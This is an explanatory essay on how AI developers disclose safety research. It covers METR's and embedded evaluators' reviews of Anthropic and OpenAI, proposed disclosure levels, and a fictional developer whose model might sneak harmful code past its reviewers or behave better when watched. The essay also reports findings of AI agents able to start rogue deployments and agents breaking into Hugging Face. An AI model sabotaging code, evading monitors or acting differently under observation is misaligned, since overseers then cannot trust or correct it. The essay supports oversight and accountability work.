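Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and private information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which private facts it could use, METR wrote the public report. Because METR reviewed companies rather than particular releases, it could cover models that nobody outside the companies had used.

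METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they lacked the means to make them highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop them. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. In other respects, the public got less than in the review of Anthropic's pilot. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing text highly relevant to its conclusions, so readers can't tell where the other cuts are.

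Before approving the use of its private information, any company could also have left without outsiders knowing. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and dropped out after seeing what METR had found, so, as in Dye's model, they can't treat a company's absence as bad news.

METR also acknowledged that it needs good relationships with the companies, that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out such claims is normal editing. But a reviewer that needs a company's permission to do another review has an incentive to judge more unflattering claims too marginal to include.

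### Proposals for sorting disclosure into levels

These arrangements differed partly because there was no agreed standard. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) considers reviews by "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. It distinguishes four levels of public reporting. The table shows how these would apply to a review of our developer's virus trials.

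| Level | What the public would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that there was a review | No public pressure to fix a serious problem |
| Statement that a review occurred | Who reviewed the biological testing, why and when | Readers may assume that the reviewer was satisfied |
| Summary report | That the trials disagree, and what the reviewer recommends | Readers can't examine the evidence |
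| Detailed report | The methods and results of each trial, and which questions remain open | More work, and more risk of exposing sensitive details |

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could correct errors and redact narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. The reviewer would say whether any redaction affected the conclusions, and the developer would publish how it plans to respond to the recommendations.

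They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the review. More developers might volunteer on those terms. But developers with bad findings would be the most likely to use the clause, so they recommend that developers not be able to block publication.

Navaie proposes a code of research practice to make safety claims easier to audit. It includes the disclosure ladder, eight principles, a scoring system and measures against gaming. The code applies to the research record behind a claim and doesn't certify that any model is safe, so a developer could follow it fully and still have a dangerous model.

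*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the strength of a safety claim should depend on who can check it. Under this proposal for NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, authors would list each safety claim in a paper, the material needed to evaluate it and the level of disclosure they want.

If a developer publishes enough for others to repeat a test, the claim based on that test gets full weight. If publication would be dangerous but a confidential panel can examine the material, the claim gets strong but qualified weight. If even a panel can't see the material, the developer must weaken the claim accordingly. The developer may mention the test as background, but can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or safe to release.

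If our developer refuses to show anyone the prompts from its virus trial, under this rule it could say that it ran a trial and found the result reassuring, but not that the trial shows the model is safe to release. That gives the developer a reason to let a reviewer see them. Reviewers could also challenge the chosen level, which makes it harder to call embarrassing material too dangerous to share.

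The rule works well for hidden evidence that supports a claim but does much less about hidden evidence against it. Our developer could publish everything about the trial in which novices did no better, earn full weight for the claim, and never mention the smaller trial. Catching that would require including unfavourable studies in the list of material needed to evaluate each claim, and someone would need a way to check that the list was complete.

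### The dispute over who controls publication

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

The following month, Reuters cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks in reporting that both companies had privately sought strict control over what evaluators could publish, as recently as October 5. The two said the companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. A third person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, said that what they regard as valuable intellectual property can overlap with what a reviewer needs to judge risk. Reuters had also seen a contract that could stop an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information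 without the company's consent.

Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it has already worked with control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

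In their replies, neither company claimed a general right to suppress bad findings. But a right to approve a new evaluator's report could have that effect, and a right to redact anything confidential could remove the evidence that makes a finding believable. The unnamed sources also described negotiating positions, which can change quickly. One source said that Anthropic's position in some of the talks appeared to have moved by October 8.

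Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. Evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it assesses.

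OpenAI's terms came a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16. It names four assessors with quite different terms: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of an outside review. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will examine OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI isn't paying Transluce. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if those redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can't publish any results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

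The restriction on internal models could matter more than the redactions, because the public knows least about those models. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests fail on one of them, it will tell the board committee but not the public.

Apollo Research has six people working at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), by Mowshowitz (cited earlier as thezvi), quotes the terms of the arrangement, under which OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangements but argues that they fall short of the promised employee-level access. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledged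 in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out.

OpenAI told its critics that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

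### What a reviewer can miss

METR's record suggests that reviewers are good at finding mistakes in what a developer shows them. METR caught a miscounted survey answer, a weak argument and a wrong statement about training. All three were in material Anthropic had handed over or in its answers to METR's questions. None of the reviews describes METR discovering a study that Anthropic hadn't mentioned. The public can't tell whether there was no important one or METR had no way to find it.

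Random sampling helps only if the reviewer can sample from everything. Suppose a developer has 10,000 transcripts, and the model deceives someone in 1% of them. A reviewer who reads 300 chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of these. With the five random samples per test that the EU code requires, the chance is about 5%. If the developer picks the transcripts, or gives the reviewer an incomplete set to sample from, finding no deception is much weaker evidence.

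This was a practical problem when METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI first allowed two days on site, which grew to six days over three trips. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after they had pointed out gaps. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators couldn't query the model involved. There was also too much to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". A reviewer can therefore fail to find the important part even when a developer hands over everything.

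METR and Redwood edited the emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They also acknowledged that they didn't want to deter developers from inviting reviewers after serious incidents, and that this affected what they chose to redact. OpenAI had less need to demand changes if the investigators were already weighing that risk.

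Staff can tell a reviewer about research that isn't in the files. But at OpenAI, Apollo may speak freely only with employees the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told public radio that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, where an employee might mention a worrying result in passing.

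Employees may also hesitate to tell outside reviewers about unpublished research. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, the dismissals give other researchers a reason to stay silent about an unpublished trial.

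Even if the researcher speaks, Apollo can't publish what it learned from the conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but perhaps not whether it concerned a failed test or a staffing plan.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators should try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. That would direct them towards studies that could overturn a key claim, instead of whichever documents the developer finds easiest to share. This approach is less likely to catch a danger that no claim mentions, so evaluators would also need some freedom to investigate unexpected findings.

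Transluce's agreement with OpenAI offers a way to check for missing studies without waiting for someone to reveal them. OpenAI decides whether to grant extra access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. If Transluce asked for a list of every study of deception that OpenAI had started in the past year, OpenAI would have to provide it or have its refusal made public.

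## Which limits on the duty are reasonable?

A developer that wants to be open still has to decide where to stop, and so does a lawmaker who writes a duty to disclose. Four rules cover most of the range:

- **Published work only.** The safety case discusses research that the developer has already made public.
- **Finished material results.** It also discusses any finished result, published or not, that could change a reader's decision.
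- **Finished material results plus relevant pending studies.** It adds unfinished studies that bear on a key claim, with any data seen so far.
- **Everything.** The developer discloses all its research on the model's safety, however minor or early.

These rules are simplified for comparison, and no law or proposal sets them out in this form. The first is the easiest to reject, because a developer could keep a bad result out of its safety case just by not publishing it. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites limited anecdotal evidence from current and former employees of AI companies that some safety research stays unpublished, partly because of worries about publicity, or goes through long embargoes.

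### Eight pieces of research

Suppose a fictional developer, Tarn, wants its newest model to write code for the systems that train its other models. Tarn argues in its safety case that the model can't carry out sabotage, because it can't get harmful code past the people and software that review its work. Tarn also holds eight items that the draft doesn't mention:

1. A finished test in which the model got harmful code past the reviewers more often than the safety case claims.
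2. A half-finished test of the same ability, with worrying early numbers.
3. A running test of whether the model can tell when it is being watched. Nobody has seen any data.
4. A study of longer coding tasks that Tarn stopped, officially because it was short of staff.
5. A failed replication of a study on an older model. The safety case cites the original study as evidence that Tarn's test method works.
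6. An outside group's confidential finding that the review software misses some kinds of harmful code.
7. A memo in which an engineer suspects, without data, that the model behaves better when it is watched.
8. A new training method, still under test, that may make the model's reasoning harder to read. Tarn plans to adopt it next month.

The table gives one reasonable way to apply each rule. "Officials" means the regulator and an outside reviewer, who would both keep the material confidential.

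| Item | Published only | Finished material results | Plus relevant pending studies | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finished contrary test | Nothing | Public: summary. Officials: data | Same | Data to all |
| 2. Half-finished test | Nothing | Nothing | Public: that early results are worrying. Officials: numbers | Numbers to all |
| 3. Running test, no data | Nothing | Nothing | Public: line in a register. Officials: study plan | Study plan to all |
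| 4. Stopped study | Nothing | Nothing | Public: line in a register and the reason. Officials: any data | Any data to all |
| 5. Failed replication | Nothing | Public: summary. Officials: data | Same | Data to all |
| 6. Outside group's finding | Nothing | Public: that it exists. Officials: the finding | Same | Public: summary. Officials: the finding |
| 7. Staff memo | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Memo to all |
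| 8. New training method | Nothing | Nothing | Public: that the case lapses on adoption. Officials: test plan | Public: outline. Officials: full description |

The second rule requires disclosure of three of the eight items, and the third requires disclosure of seven. Tarn's board should see at least as much as the officials, because the board decides first.

An outsider who read only Tarn's draft could still find faults in it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines a real argument of this kind. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. It said a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation to do that, and that Gemini lacked them.

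Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the published case and found historical counterexamples, such as the faulty CrowdStrike software update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024 without anyone hiding anything. They also judged DeepMind's tests to be weak evidence that the model wasn't stealthy enough to be dangerous in real use. A good reviewer could raise similar objections to Tarn's draft, but could not learn from it that any of the eight items existed.

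### How important, and how mature?

A finding's importance depends on both how likely it is to matter and how bad the outcome would be, as in the Basic case on merger talks. AI proposals set different thresholds. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a deliberately low threshold for misbehaviour that staff observe in models used inside the company. A developer would report a model's unauthorised action, or odd behaviour worth investigating, even if it caused no serious harm. METR set a higher threshold for its own work when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, promising a further review if Anthropic made changes that "materially affect our opinions".

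METR could apply that test fairly easily because it knew what its own opinions rested on. A developer has to guess what would change someone else's mind, and it benefits from guessing that a bad result wouldn't. So the higher bar makes sense for the main text of the safety case, and the lower one for what the regulator receives.

Navaie would scale the burden to how the research is used. Researchers with an early idea would only have to label it as conjecture, record their uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. For claims that justify a deployment, they would have to follow his full code, which includes reporting null results and keeping records that nobody can secretly alter. The engineer's memo could therefore stay brief and informal. The failed replication would face the strictest standard, because Tarn relies on the original study to justify using the model.

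Authors also propose different standards for how mature a finding must be, but these are compatible because one applies to warnings and the other to reassurance. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* proposes that companies disclose breakthrough capabilities as soon as they discover them. Navaie wants an independent replication or a determined attempt to refute a result before anyone relies on a claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk. Tarn could report five worrying successes with a caveat about the small sample, but five reassuring failures would be a poor reason to release the model.

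Maturity is also easy to manipulate. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns of researchers who stop a test when the results are favorable, switch the outcome they measure or report selectively. Under its proposed template, researchers would fix the model version, settings and exact prompts in advance and disclose any pilot tests. If Tarn had filled in such a template, it couldn't later describe its stopped study as a pilot that didn't count.

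*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) adds that testers should also register their decision criteria before anyone decides on deployment. Tarn would have to say in advance how many successful attempts would make it hold the model back. This would be a large change, because preregistration is "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", according to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026). That paper reports a preregistered study, so the practice is at least feasible.

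But a register made at the start can't settle which studies are relevant. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that high-risk organisations register their research plans with authorities, who would screen the plans for restricted work. It concedes that the effects of research are hard to predict. When Tarn began work on its new training method, perhaps nobody thought about sabotage. Tarn should therefore recheck its list of studies when it writes the safety case, looking for any that now bear on a key claim.

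### Whose knowledge counts, and which models?

The narrowest duty would cover only what the safety case's writers know. Tarn could then leave out the contrary test if the team that ran it never spoke to the team writing the safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that the organisation, rather than named employees, be the author of any safety case that supports a deployment. They reason that the organisation takes responsibility for the release, and that people find it easier to criticise a company's document than a colleague's.

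Their recommendation has a useful consequence that they don't discuss. If Tarn is the author of the safety case, it can't easily claim that it didn't know about its own test. Medical device makers must report what they should reasonably know. That standard would go further and give Tarn a reason to search its records first.

Contractors are a harder case, and none of these proposals settles whether the duty should cover their findings. It seems reasonable to include anything a contractor learns while working on the model, since a developer could otherwise avoid disclosure by outsourcing its most awkward tests. It would be unreasonable to hold Tarn responsible for findings that an unrelated laboratory never mentioned.

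The outside group told Tarn about the finding, but Tarn promised to keep it confidential. Delaney and colleagues think that confidentiality alone shouldn't keep material safety information from a regulator with the legal authority to receive it. Tarn could therefore give the regulator the finding and tell the public only that it exists. Tarn should make sure its contracts with outside groups allow this.

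Authors also differ on which models to cover. Delaney and colleagues focus on internal systems that are riskier than anything the developer has released, because they are more capable, have fewer safeguards or were trained in a new way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. Charnock and colleagues focus on the work a model does, such as generating training data or testing other models, and would cover a model that does this work even if it is also public. Their definition suits Tarn better, because sabotage depends heavily on what the model has access to.

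Neither definition directly covers research on older models. Delaney and colleagues let developers reuse expensive recent tests that are still valid, which saves time. It would be fair to require a developer that cites old results in its favour to disclose old results against it too. Tarn could leave out the failed replication if it stopped citing the original study and had no other reason to think the replication mattered.

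### Cut-off dates and updates

Tarn could stop its full analysis two weeks before its board decides and add a short note on any important late results, as drug companies do in their yearly reports.

Safety cases also need an expiry date. The fictional coding-agent case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* expires after three months. If the company replaces the underlying model before then, the agent loses permission to merge code until someone rechecks the case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* likewise treats a safety case as a living document, with dated evidence that readers can trace to earlier versions of the system.

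Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to state in advance what would invalidate the case. They point out that developers who make inability arguments are often working to improve the very abilities whose absence makes the model safe. Tarn knows it will adopt its new training method next month, so it should say that the case lapses when it does, unless it can explain why the argument will still hold.

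Delaney and colleagues also propose that a developer send a new report within 14 days if new evidence shows that the model's ability, inclination or opportunity to do harm has increased since the last one. The new report is comprehensive if the safety case has largely failed, and targeted if only part of it has. A quarterly report covers small changes that add up. If Tarn's half-finished test ended badly on March 1, the regulator would hear by March 15, whereas a developer that reported only every quarter might wait until the end of May.

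Charnock and colleagues would combine a reporting trigger with a 90-day schedule. They worry that triggers depend on developers monitoring themselves, and that frequent triggers could tempt developers to rush their reports. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce because a regulator can see when a report is late, but not when a developer has ignored a trigger.

### A line, a summary or the data?

How much a developer should disclose about each item depends partly on who will read it. Navaie's scale of disclosure has four levels. At the most open level, researchers publish their code, results and, where the law allows, data. At the second, they redact sensitive details before publishing. At the third, they share sensitive material only with vetted outsiders. At the fourth, they delay the release but immediately disclose that the material exists and explain the delay.

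To stop developers from hiding embarrassing results this way, Navaie would have a committee that includes outsiders sign each restriction. Its members would record who could misuse the material, how much harm that could do, whether redaction would be enough, which level applies and when to reconsider. Others could appeal to a second committee. This is a lot of work for one line in a register, but it seems proportionate for a finding like the outside group's, which could show a model or an attacker how to get past Tarn's software.

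Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a simpler minimum. A developer that withholds evidence should say that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. They focus mainly on evidence the argument depends on. For counter-evidence, the equivalent would be to name the claim it weakens. Delaney and colleagues also want developers to explain why they left out any expected kind of evidence, because readers otherwise can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the testing.

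*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), an earlier proposal, sorts information by subject. Details of current and upcoming training runs would go only to government. Risk assessments, incidents and evidence of dangerous capabilities would also go to independent experts and to other developers that share their own information. The categories overlap, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge, and Tarn's training method belongs to both. Tarn could give the government a full description and tell the experts and other developers only that the method may make the model harder to monitor.

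### Releasing now or waiting for the half-finished test

Tarn's unfinished test will consist of 100 attempts by the model to get harmful code past reviewers. Suppose 5% of attempts succeed if the model lacks real skill at this, and 15% succeed if it has the skill. Five of the first 40 attempts have succeeded, which is about five times as likely if the model has the skill than if it lacks it. A board that was 95% confident the model lacked the skill should now be about 79% confident.

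The other 60 attempts will take four weeks, and the delay will cost $20 million. Releasing a skilled model would cause $300 million of harm on average, including harm to people outside the company. Tarn could prevent that harm by spending $100 million on stronger review before the release.

If Tarn releases the model now, the expected cost is $62 million (21% of $300 million). If it strengthens the review immediately, the cost is $100 million. Waiting costs about $51 million, which is $20 million for the delay and about $31 million for what follows. Tarn would strengthen the review if at least seven of the remaining attempts succeeded. That rule would miss a skilled model about 18% of the time and raise a false alarm about 3% of the time.

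| Assumptions | Release now | Strengthen review first | Wait four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $62 million | $100 million | **$51 million** |
| Delay costs $40 million | **$62 million** | $100 million | $71 million |
| Harm is $100 million | **$21 million** | $100 million | $41 million |
| Harm is $3 billion | $620 million | $100 million | **$78 million** |

The cheapest choice in each row is in bold, and all the figures are invented. Waiting isn't always best, but a board that didn't know about the early numbers would put the expected cost of an immediate release at only $15 million (5% of $300 million). That is less than the cost of the delay alone, so the board would release the model. The early numbers are material because they change the decision, even though they are far from proof.

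The same figures suggest a more modest duty for the test that is still running, whose results nobody has seen. If the loss from delay were the same, a board with 95% confidence would release the model whether or not it knew about that test. It would still need to know when the results were due, so that it could reconsider.

Suppose also that only $30 million of the $300 million in harm would fall on Tarn. An immediate release would then cost Tarn about $6 million on average, and a selfish board would choose it even after seeing the early numbers. This is a reason to give the numbers to a regulator as well as the board.

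### The case for a narrower rule

One argument for limiting the duty to finished material results is that a broader duty would be too unclear to enforce. A regulator can check a finished result, but whether a pending study bears on a key claim is a prediction, and honest people will disagree about it. Depending on how cautious they were, developers would list anywhere from hundreds of studies to none, and a regulator would struggle to prove them wrong.

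A duty to disclose pending studies could discourage staff from starting them, just as a duty to disclose bad results could. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* argues that an emphasis on safety cases already makes employees less likely to look for evidence of risk. At Tarn, the engineer might never test the suspicion in her memo if doing so meant telling a regulator.

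These are good reasons to keep the duty short and specific, for example by covering only studies that Tarn has formally approved and that test a key claim. They are weaker reasons to leave out pending studies altogether. If Tarn had to report only finished results, within 14 days, a regulator would eventually learn about the half-finished test, but perhaps only after the release. Tarn also decides when a study is finished, so it could avoid disclosure by running a few more attempts.

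### The case for a wider rule

The best argument for disclosing everything is that every narrower rule lets the developer decide what matters. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* considers the objection that companies can hide damaging evidence or avoid looking for it, so they should have to show that going ahead is safe. Otherwise, a lack of evidence of danger could be taken as permission to go ahead. The post agrees that the burden of proof belongs on developers, but predicts that an emphasis on safety cases would mostly produce bad safety cases.

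Weak items can also add up. Suppose the memo, the outside group's finding and the stopped study are each twice as likely to exist if Tarn's main claim is false. Any one of them alone should lower a reader's confidence in the claim from 95% to about 90%, which Tarn could call immaterial. If they are independent, all three together should lower it to about 70%. A rule applied to each item separately could fail to account for this combined effect, as it could with the Seroxat trials.

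A safety case that contained everything would be unreadable, and much of it would be unsafe to publish. Giving reviewers the right to see everything instead would avoid both problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes four levels of outside scrutiny and gives very rough costs. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks or months with limited private information, for about $300,000 to $600,000, and can't detect deliberate concealment. At the second level, they spend months checking internal documents and repeating some of the company's tests, for $1 million or more, and can catch selective reporting in the areas they examine.

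Auditors can examine any system, process or decision only at the third level, which should let them detect most concealment. The paper estimates that auditing at this level could cost several million dollars a year and calls it at least very difficult today. It recommends the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At the second level, Tarn's auditors might find the memo if they happened to sample the right files or interview the engineer.
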